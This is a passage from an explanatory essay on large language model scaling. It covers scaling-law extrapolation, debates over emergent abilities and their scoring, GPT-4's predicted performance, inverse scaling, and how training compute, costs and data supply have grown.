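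The choice of training runs affects how far a fitted formula can extrapolate. If every model in an experiment has 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together, and researchers can't tell which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that when formulas fitted to such runs were used to predict the loss of models with other ratios, DeepMind's had an average R² of 0.78 and OpenAI's 0.50. Separately, *Skaling* (2026) found that the errors of DeepMind's formula were about three times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it. A newer formula was more accurate for somewhat larger models or datasets, but at the greatest distance from the fitted range it was hardly better when both formulas were fitted to the full set of runs.

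The floor is harder to estimate than the losses themselves. DeepMind's original constants put GPT-3's loss at 1.98 and the corrected ones put it at 2.01, a difference of less than 2%. But the original constants put that loss 0.28 above the floor and the corrected ones put it 0.19 above, so the original estimate of the room for improvement is about 50% larger. Scaling laws are therefore a poor guide to how close language models are to the lowest loss they could reach.

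The forecasts also assume that the developer has enough fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on less than one pass through the data, and their formula does not account for repeated text. They also found that the best model size began to grow more slowly at the highest computing budgets, which suggests that even their recommended models may be too large.

Each of these curves describes a particular recipe of network, text and training procedure. A developer can use it to estimate the same recipe's error with ten times the compute, which is enough to plan the next training run, but not to predict the effect of improving the recipe. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated from the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 that the company's progress in pretraining had sped up since the start of the year.

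## Whether lower error brings new abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, not its abilities, so the case for scaling first also depends on premise 2, that lower loss brings useful abilities. GPT-3 was the first large test of this premise, in 2020.

### What GPT-3 learned from examples

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and gave them all the same tests. Developers had usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its parameters on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put some solved examples into the model's input, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. For example, if the input lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another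 English word, the most likely continuation is that word's translation.

In-context learning means picking up a task from the input alone. In the few-shot setting, the input usually had 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once. The one-shot setting had a single example, and the zero-shot setting had only an instruction.

Larger models were also better at using examples. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage, but a model given no examples has no indication that the next word must end the sentence. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions and added solved ones to the prompt. This raised GPT-3's score from 76% to 86% but lowered the smallest model's from 43% to 22%.

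The table gives few-shot scores, in per cent, for four of the eight models.

| Task | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 32.1 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 57.0 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Restoring a word with rotated letters | 14.5 | 21.9 | 27.7 | 37.9 |
| Removing random symbols from a word | 4.2 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
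| Two-digit addition | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Restoring a reversed word | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Factual knowledge improved steadily as models grew. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat a system fine-tuned for such questions that could also search 21 million documents. Harder arithmetic appeared only at the largest size. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got less than 10%. The same happened on the hardest round of ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The smaller models stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 reached 40%.

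Models of every size failed at other tasks, such as reversing the letters in a word. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on Word in Context (WiC), which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, while random guessing would have scored 50%. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

The jumps in the last column look more abrupt than they should because the steps between model sizes are uneven. Each model up to 13 billion parameters is at most about three times larger than the one before, but GPT-3 is thirteen times larger than the next largest model. Even a smooth curve would look like a jump with no measurements in between. The uneven steps can't be the whole explanation, though, since accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 12% to 56% when the model only doubled in size.

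Memorisation doesn't explain GPT-3's arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake that someone doing the sum would make. The check was weaker for the other tests. A software bug had left some test material in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers rescored GPT-3 on the questions that seemed clean, and most scores hardly changed.

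GPT-3 quickly overturned one sceptical forecast. A few weeks earlier, Bisk and colleagues had pointed out that doubling the size of the best model had added only 1.5 points on the LAMBADA benchmark, and had concluded that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3, ten times the size of the previous record holder, added 8 points without examples in the prompt and 18 with them. Still, Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, noted that training gives every token equal weight, however trivial, and expected that scaling up prediction alone would eventually hit limits. They suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images, all of which OpenAI later used.

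### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Two years later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's arithmetic. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Scores for such abilities stay near chance over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then climb steeply. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

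Some techniques also worked only on large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, helped only models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. In one study, fine-tuning on written instructions improved a model with 68 billion parameters but worsened one with 8 billion.

The most instructive case was WiC, the test that GPT-3 had failed. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 failed because it processed text in only one direction, and they proposed trying a large model that processed it in both. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design but had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3, and it scored above chance. The ability had needed more scale, and a laboratory that accepted the earlier explanation would have spent its money on a redesign.

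This was good news for supporters of scaling, but it made the scaling hypothesis even harder to refute, because they could respond to any failure by asking for another tenfold increase in scale.

The thresholds also depended on the training data and method, not just the task. GPT-3's model family began to manage three-digit addition at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but Google's LaMDA family needed 10^23. A better method can lower a threshold substantially. When researchers fine-tuned models to write out their intermediate steps, the technique began to help with eight-digit addition in models with only 40 million parameters.

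### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (c/N)^a. The probability p of getting one token right is then e raised to minus the loss. If an answer has K tokens and earns a point only when all of them are right, and if errors are independent, the score is

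$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^{K}=\exp\!\left(-K\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}\right)$$

For a ten-token answer, this gives the following scores.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 0.43 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
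| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% lifts the score only from almost nothing to 11%. Raising it from 80% to 95%, half as large an improvement, lifts the score from 11% to 60%. Small tests make the jump look even sharper, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using the GPT-3 family on multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers but changed the scoring to count how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct. Under this scoring, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

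*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) examined the published claims for the more than 200 tests in BIG-bench. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities had appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, the second of which gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by how much probability the model had put on the correct option, the sudden jumps in score disappeared. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in small image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

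The formula assumes that the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. But developers often have it take the most likely token every time, and then the probability of the right token matters less than its rank. A right token with a probability of 0.28 might rank first or third. In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often the right token ranked first in 24 models. They found that this too improves as a power law with model size, so the same S-shaped curve follows.

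Scoring explains a lot of the abruptness, but not all of it. On two-digit addition, GPT-3's score rose from 12% to 56% with one doubling in model size. If every answer had three digits, an assumption that favors the scoring explanation, the smaller model got about 49% of digits right and the larger one 82%. That rise is gentler than the published one but still steep for a single doubling. Wei and colleagues had already raised a similar doubt: partial credit can't matter on tests where the answer is a single choice, as it was in many of their examples. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question does change abruptly when the right option becomes more likely than a wrong one, but the average over thousands of questions should still rise smoothly unless many answers change at about the same model size.

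Later experiments found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on MMLU and a similar Chinese test, even the probability of the correct answer starts to improve only once pretraining loss has fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that differ only in their random starting point. On an addition test, their results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure. A laboratory that trains one model of each size could therefore see a jump partly by chance. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported cases but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues had similarly written that some published emergent abilities were mirages, but that language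 models might well have others.

The critique helps forecasters when small models already get some tokens of an answer right, because it makes sense to extrapolate that partial success instead of the score for the whole answer. But users often need all of it to be correct. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account, so smooth improvement per token can still mean a sudden change in what a model is useful for. Forecasters also cannot measure progress toward an ability that nobody has thought to test.

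### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI used this kind of extrapolation for its next large model, GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a run of that size was too expensive to adjust by trial and error, so the company needed to predict the result. Shortly after training began, its researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, which had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The fit predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately, and this is still the best single piece of evidence for premise 1.

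The second prediction bears on premise 2. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model passes one if its program works. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and found that, over a set P of problems,

$$-\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right]=\alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Taking the logarithm is the remedy that the critique of emergence suggests. If a program works only when K tokens are all right, its pass rate is p^K, and the logarithm of that is just K times the logarithm of p, which changes smoothly.

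OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its prediction for the third-easiest group, the one it chose to show, was very accurate. Its predictions for four other groups were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could apply the method only to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of tries. It could predict how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that small models solved occasionally, but not whether GPT-4 would solve the ones they never solved, which are the kind Wei and colleagues were writing about. The report also contains no such forecast for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom tenth.

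### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Language models can get worse at some tasks as they grow, even though their loss falls. *Inverse Scaling* (McenzieKenzie, 2023) describes 11 datasets of such tasks, collected through a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize, and proposes four causes. Larger models have memorised more, so they may repeat a familiar phrase when told to change it, for example ending "too many cooks spoil the" with "broth" after an instruction to end it with "soup". They are better at imitating bad patterns in their training text. They may solve an easier task hidden inside the real one. They may also draw the wrong lesson from solved examples that are correct but misleading.

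The Hindsight Neglect task belongs to the last group. Someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and happens to win. Taking the bet was still a bad decision, because it loses $88 on average. But in all the solved examples, good decisions turn out well and bad ones badly, so a model can match their answers by looking only at the outcome. Accuracy fell with size across several of OpenAI's models, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

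*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) also reports reversals. On six of the 11 prize tasks, performance fell with model size and then rose again in the largest models. When the input included one solved example, performance did not keep falling on any of the 11. A downward trend is therefore no safer to extrapolate than an upward one. Most of the exceptions to premise 2 turned out to be temporary, but OpenAI listed Hindsight Neglect in its report as an example of something it still could not predict.

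Researchers keep finding newer exceptions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems from standard benchmarks on which larger open models, of up to 405 billion parameters, do worse than smaller ones. These are 4% to 11% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. Anyone who searches a large set for such problems will find some by chance, so the size of the gap on them means little. Telling the models to answer briefly reversed the ranking, a more useful result because it suggests that the larger models had the ability but failed to show it in long answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they use more computation to reason before answering.

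### Predicting single tasks from loss

Average scores across many tests rise smoothly with scale, but scores on single tests are much less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend.

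Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any given task, so two models can have the same loss although one is better at grammar and the other at facts. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how much information averaging removes. They trained a small network to forecast a language model's scores on 66 tasks, using the scores from the first fifth of a training run and the probabilities the model had given to 256,000 separate tokens. Its forecasts for the rest of the run were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The usual method, an S-shaped curve that turns average loss into a score, was off by 3.6 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. A version of the network given only average probabilities did worse than the full one.

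These errors look small partly because the models were small. The network learned from models with at most a billion parameters, which barely improve on hard tests. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from earlier runs would have been off by only 3.9 points, so even a perfect method could have improved little on that guess. The full method was off by 2.0. The task was also easier than OpenAI's, since it meant forecasting the rest of a run already under way, while OpenAI had to predict a model a thousand times larger. The largest models in the tests had 12 billion parameters.

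Researchers still disagree about whether equal loss means equal ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as their pretraining data is the same, even if they differ in size and design. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical losses performed quite differently. Post-training weakens the link further, because it can greatly change a model's scores without more pretraining. The safest version of Premise 2 is therefore that, with the same data and post-training, a model with a lower loss will usually do better on most tasks. A laboratory can use this to plan, but not to predict which new product the next model will make possible.

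### Meaning, reasoning and reliability

Some critics thought the approach measured the wrong thing. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued that a language model has access only to the form of language. People connect words to things in the world and to what a speaker wants to get across, but the training text contains only the words. A model can therefore learn which words go together and produce fluent text, and readers supply the meaning because they are used to words coming from a person. On this view, a high benchmark score may show only that the model exploited patterns in the test.

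*Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In the paper's thought experiment, an intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

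One testable part of this argument has not held up. Bender and Koller found that GPT-2 couldn't complete "three plus five equals", and they suggested that no model trained purely on text could. In the same year, GPT-3, which was trained purely on text, got every two-digit addition right. It also wrote plausible sentences with invented words after reading a single definition, although Brown and colleagues showed only a handful of these and did not score them. Current models give sensible advice about situations that no text describes exactly, but they are weaker evidence against the argument than GPT-3 was. Developers now also train them on images and on feedback about whether their answers worked, so they don't learn from form alone.

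Benchmarks can't settle whether such a model understands what it writes or means anything by it. Someone who thinks that understanding requires a body, or an intention to communicate, can accept every test result and still deny that the model understands. Others think that understanding is just the ability to answer, explain and apply, and they will say that enough results prove it. The two sides disagree about what "understanding" means. The scaling-first strategy doesn't depend on who is right, because premise 2 requires only that the models can do useful things.

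In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws track how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them, and that they are observations that could stop holding at any time. He wrote that models larger than GPT-3 were already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He thought deep learning was good at producing rough results where mistakes did little harm, but that reliable reasoning would still need the hybrid systems he had proposed in 2020.

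Marcus's forecast about reasoning soon proved wrong. A year later, GPT-4 scored 95% on a test of everyday common sense, up from 86% for GPT-3.5, and 92% on school mathematics problems, up from 57%. OpenAI had included some of the mathematics test's practice problems in GPT-4's training data, which makes that comparison less reliable. Models now prove new theorems and carry out long programming tasks. More pretraining contributed, but much of the later progress came from training models to reason at length. Many systems also run programs and use proof checkers, which are symbolic tools of the kind Marcus recommended, though a neural network still controls how they are used.

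His complaint about reliability has held up better. Models in late 2026 make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did, but they still state falsehoods with confidence and sometimes fail at things people find easy. The formula for ten-token answers shows why mistakes matter more in longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake in 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so in 90%. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps. The formula underestimates the success rate of a model that notices its mistakes and fixes them, so error correction can matter as much as a lower error rate on long tasks.

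## Supercomputers, data and money: how training runs grew

If lower loss usually brings a better model, laboratories next need more compute. Premise 3 is that developers can increase compute and data many-fold for years to come. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. By 2025, the largest publicly known run had taken about 1,600 times as much. Developers achieved this with more chips, faster chips and longer runs, each of which has its own limit.

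### What goes into a training run

Four numbers determine the training compute:

$$C=n\times p\times u\times t$$

Here n is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak speed, u is the utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) and t is the time in seconds.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs), each with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second (125 teraFLOP/s). At 30% utilisation, 10,000 V100s would perform 3.75 × 10^17 operations per second and complete GPT-3's training computation in about ten days. The real run may have used fewer chips for longer.

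Training time depends heavily on utilisation. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend part of the time waiting for numbers from memory or other chips. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy used in training, assumes no waiting and a slightly faster V100, and estimates that 10,000 chips would need less than three days. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, assumes 28 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 22% of the peak, and estimates 13 days.

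A model like GPT-3 also doesn't fit on one chip. At two bytes each, its 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes, while a V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory. Even a server with several GPUs can be too small, as Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, point out. Engineers therefore split the work, usually combining these methods:

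- In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different text and average their adjustments after each step, so that they stay identical.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic within each layer of the model.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and each group passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line.

Training on thousands of chips requires fast links between them. A server with a 400-gigabit-per-second connection can send a full set of GPT-3's parameters in seven seconds, while a one-gigabit office network would need 47 minutes. The chips have to exchange numbers at every step, so a slow network would leave them idle most of the time, and ten thousand GPUs in ten thousand homes would be almost useless for this kind of training.

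Even with fast links, a careless combination of the methods works badly on thousands of chips. Narayanan and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, found a combination that ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 newer GPUs at 52% of their peak speed, or 502 petaFLOP/s in total. At that speed, the computation used to train GPT-3 would take about a week. Scaling depended on this kind of software as well as on chips, because without it a laboratory could not have used more money to train a larger model.

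### The machines of 2020 to 2023

In May 2020, ten months after investing in OpenAI, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer for the company's exclusive use. The machine had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores, and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. According to Microsoft, it would have ranked among the top five on the TOP500 list of the world's supercomputers. In the same announcement, Microsoft described its own 17-billion-parameter model as the largest publicly available language model. OpenAI published GPT-3, which was ten times that size, later that month.

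OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "larger-scale systems are an important component in training more powerful models". Microsoft also wanted to offer similar computing power to other customers of its cloud business, Azure. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, compared the project to Formula 1 racing, where carmakers develop technology that later goes into family cars. Microsoft could therefore hope to earn something from the investment even if OpenAI's models never made money.

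Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and connects thousands of them into units called pods. In 2022 it trained PaLM on 6,144 TPUs in two pods and reported a utilisation of 46%. Meta announced its Research SuperCluster in January 2022 with 6,080 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, and expanded it to 16,000 in 2023. A company's total stock of chips is a poor guide to the size of any one run, because many projects share the chips. Meta used 2,048 A100s for about three weeks to train the largest version of its model LLaMA.

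OpenAI disclosed neither the compute nor the number of chips used to train GPT-4. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates the compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates are consistent if the chips ran at 30% to 33% of their peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s, which is plausible. Both may come from the same leak, though, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

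In the table, "est." stands for an estimate by outsiders.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | V100s, number undisclosed |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6,144 TPUs |
| LLaMA, largest version | February 2023 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 2,048 A100s |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 (est.) | about 25,000 A100s (est.) |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 (est.) | TPUs, number undisclosed |
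| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (est.) | undisclosed |

### How fast training compute grew

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with an uncertainty range of 3.7 to 4.6. A model counts as notable if, for example, it set a record on a well-known test or many researchers cited it. Among models in the top ten by compute at release, growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The training compute of language models grew faster than that until about 2020, because they started far behind systems for images and games and were catching up.

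These rates are well below the one in OpenAI's 2018 study, which found compute doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Epoch suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments used far less computing power than researchers could already get, so training runs grew quickly until about 10^22 FLOP, when they began to need large dedicated clusters. Two of DeepMind's Go programs also distorted the early trend, because most of their compute went into simulating games. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, was the last system in OpenAI's count.

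Epoch then checked whether its rate could have predicted the largest models of 2023. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-3 gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release date and 4 × 10^25 by Gemini Ultra's, both close to the estimates for those models. However, the data used to calculate the rate included those models, which weakens the test. Based only on models released by June 2020, growth was 3.2-fold or 6.9-fold a year, depending on which models are counted. Those rates give between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, so a forecaster in 2020 could have predicted only roughly the right order of magnitude.

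Anthropic's 2023 forecast of a thousandfold increase in five years amounts to fourfold growth a year. The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply almost exactly the same rate, with a 25-fold increase in 28 months.

Epoch AI also found that, since 2018, the number of chips in a run had risen 1.7-fold a year, the length of a run 1.5-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth in computing power, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation seems to have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models.

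Run length is the first of these to hit a limit. Chips and algorithms improve quickly, so a team that waits and starts with better ones can overtake a team that began a very long run earlier. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Unless something else made up for the lost 1.5-fold yearly growth in run length, training compute would then grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold.

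### The pause in 2025

The largest runs did not always produce the best models. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each new generation of GPT. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

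Part of the reason was a shortage of chips. In an interview with Transformer, Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, and the company also needed GPUs to serve users and test new methods.

OpenAI had also found that post-training was cheaper to scale. Epoch illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods for training models to reason, the same $2 million of post-training could produce equal performance from a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies by test, but it explains why a company in a hurry would choose the smaller model. The pause therefore shows that a laboratory can have better uses for its next billion dollars, a possibility that advocates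 of scaling first tend to ignore. It isn't evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped working.

The pause may now be over. According to Cotra and Denain, the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 fell by only about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and have since fallen by 0.156 a year. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power almost at once. This fits the timing, but the losses alone can't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better data and methods.

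Epoch AI's September 2026 figures still list Grok 4's training run as the largest known, 14 months after the model's release. Fourfold annual growth would have produced a run about five times larger in that time. Such a run may exist without being publicly known, since companies now disclose very little about how they train their models.

### What a run costs

The cost of a training run depends on how one accounts for the chips, because they are still useful when the run ends. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts only the value the hardware loses during the run, plus the electricity. By this measure, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Gemini Ultra $30 million. The cost of frontier runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with an uncertainty range of 2.0 to 2.9. Compute grew faster than cost because each dollar bought more of it every year.

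The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the training run. A company can spread that sum over several models and years, but it has to raise the money first, so the purchase price is a better indicator of who can take part than the cost of the run.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models, including experiments and researchers. Staff pay, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the estimated total, and energy only 2% to 6%.

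The paper predicted that, if the trend continued, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Epoch later estimated that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. The trend gives about $300 million for July 2025, when Grok 4 was released, so if both estimates count the same things, costs were somewhat ahead of the trend. Dario Amodei had expected a training run costing close to $1 billion as early as 2024, which seems to have been too soon.

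### Whether the text will run out

Compute is of little use for pretraining without text. An open reconstruction of GPT-2's dataset has about 9 billion tokens, according to Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens and Chinchilla 1.4 trillion. If a developer trains on r tokens per parameter, the estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

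$$D=\sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

so fourfold growth in compute doubles the need for text every year. With Chinchilla's ratio of 20, a run as large as Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens if all the compute went into pretraining.

The amount of text people write does not double every year. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch forecast that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024 because developers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and scientific papers, and that a model could read the same text several times with little loss. In the new forecast, which Longterm Wiki summarises, they estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

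The formula shows why the range is so wide. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 50 times the size of Grok 4's. If training compute grew fourfold a year, runs would reach that size in mid-2028. But companies often use much higher ratios to save on running costs, up to 100 times Chinchilla's according to Patel and Han. At ten times Chinchilla's ratio, the text would run out at 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, which runs would reach in late 2026 at the same growth rate.

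The deadline in the first forecast has passed, and pretraining at OpenAI has sped up instead of stalling. Training on the same text more than once helps a little. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes through a dataset were almost as good as fresh text. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes are worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality. Repetition may therefore stretch the supply of text a few times over, but a developer who already relies on it can't get the same gain again when the next run is ten times larger.

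Developers have also become much better at choosing training text. Patel and Han tested this by training small models with combinations of published datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025, then scoring them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3, and the result may not hold for larger models. A small model needs carefully chosen text because it can't store much, while a large one can still benefit from a lot of mediocre text. Filtering also has a limit because it reduces the amount of text available.

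Synthetic data, text that models write for training other models, has no obvious limit. The leading laboratories use it widely. Patel and Han did not test whether it can replace human writing without making models worse, but they see no particular reason to expect it to fail. If it did, the largest source of pretraining gains in their experiment would run out, because the internet won't grow fast enough to make up for the loss.

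Reinforcement learning needs problems instead of text. A model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, software checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, so they could multiply the smaller amount cheaply. Epoch cites an estimate that the compute used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and any further increase would be as expensive as enlarging the whole run. Developers must also create the problems and the software that checks the answers. The data shortage has therefore partly become a shortage of good tasks, which developers can make with enough work.

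### Power, chips and capital

Data centres have grown faster than training runs. Epoch AI measures a data centre's size by the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. (An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100.) In September 2024 the largest AI data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. By May 2026 Meta's Prometheus had the equivalent of 760,000, and the record had been doubling every seven months. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since taken the lead.

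At 30% utilisation, the whole of Prometheus could have supplied GPT-3's compute in about 23 minutes and Grok 4's in 25 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take less than two months. Companies have therefore already built machines large enough for the next step. Whether they use a whole site for a single run depends on what else they could do with it.

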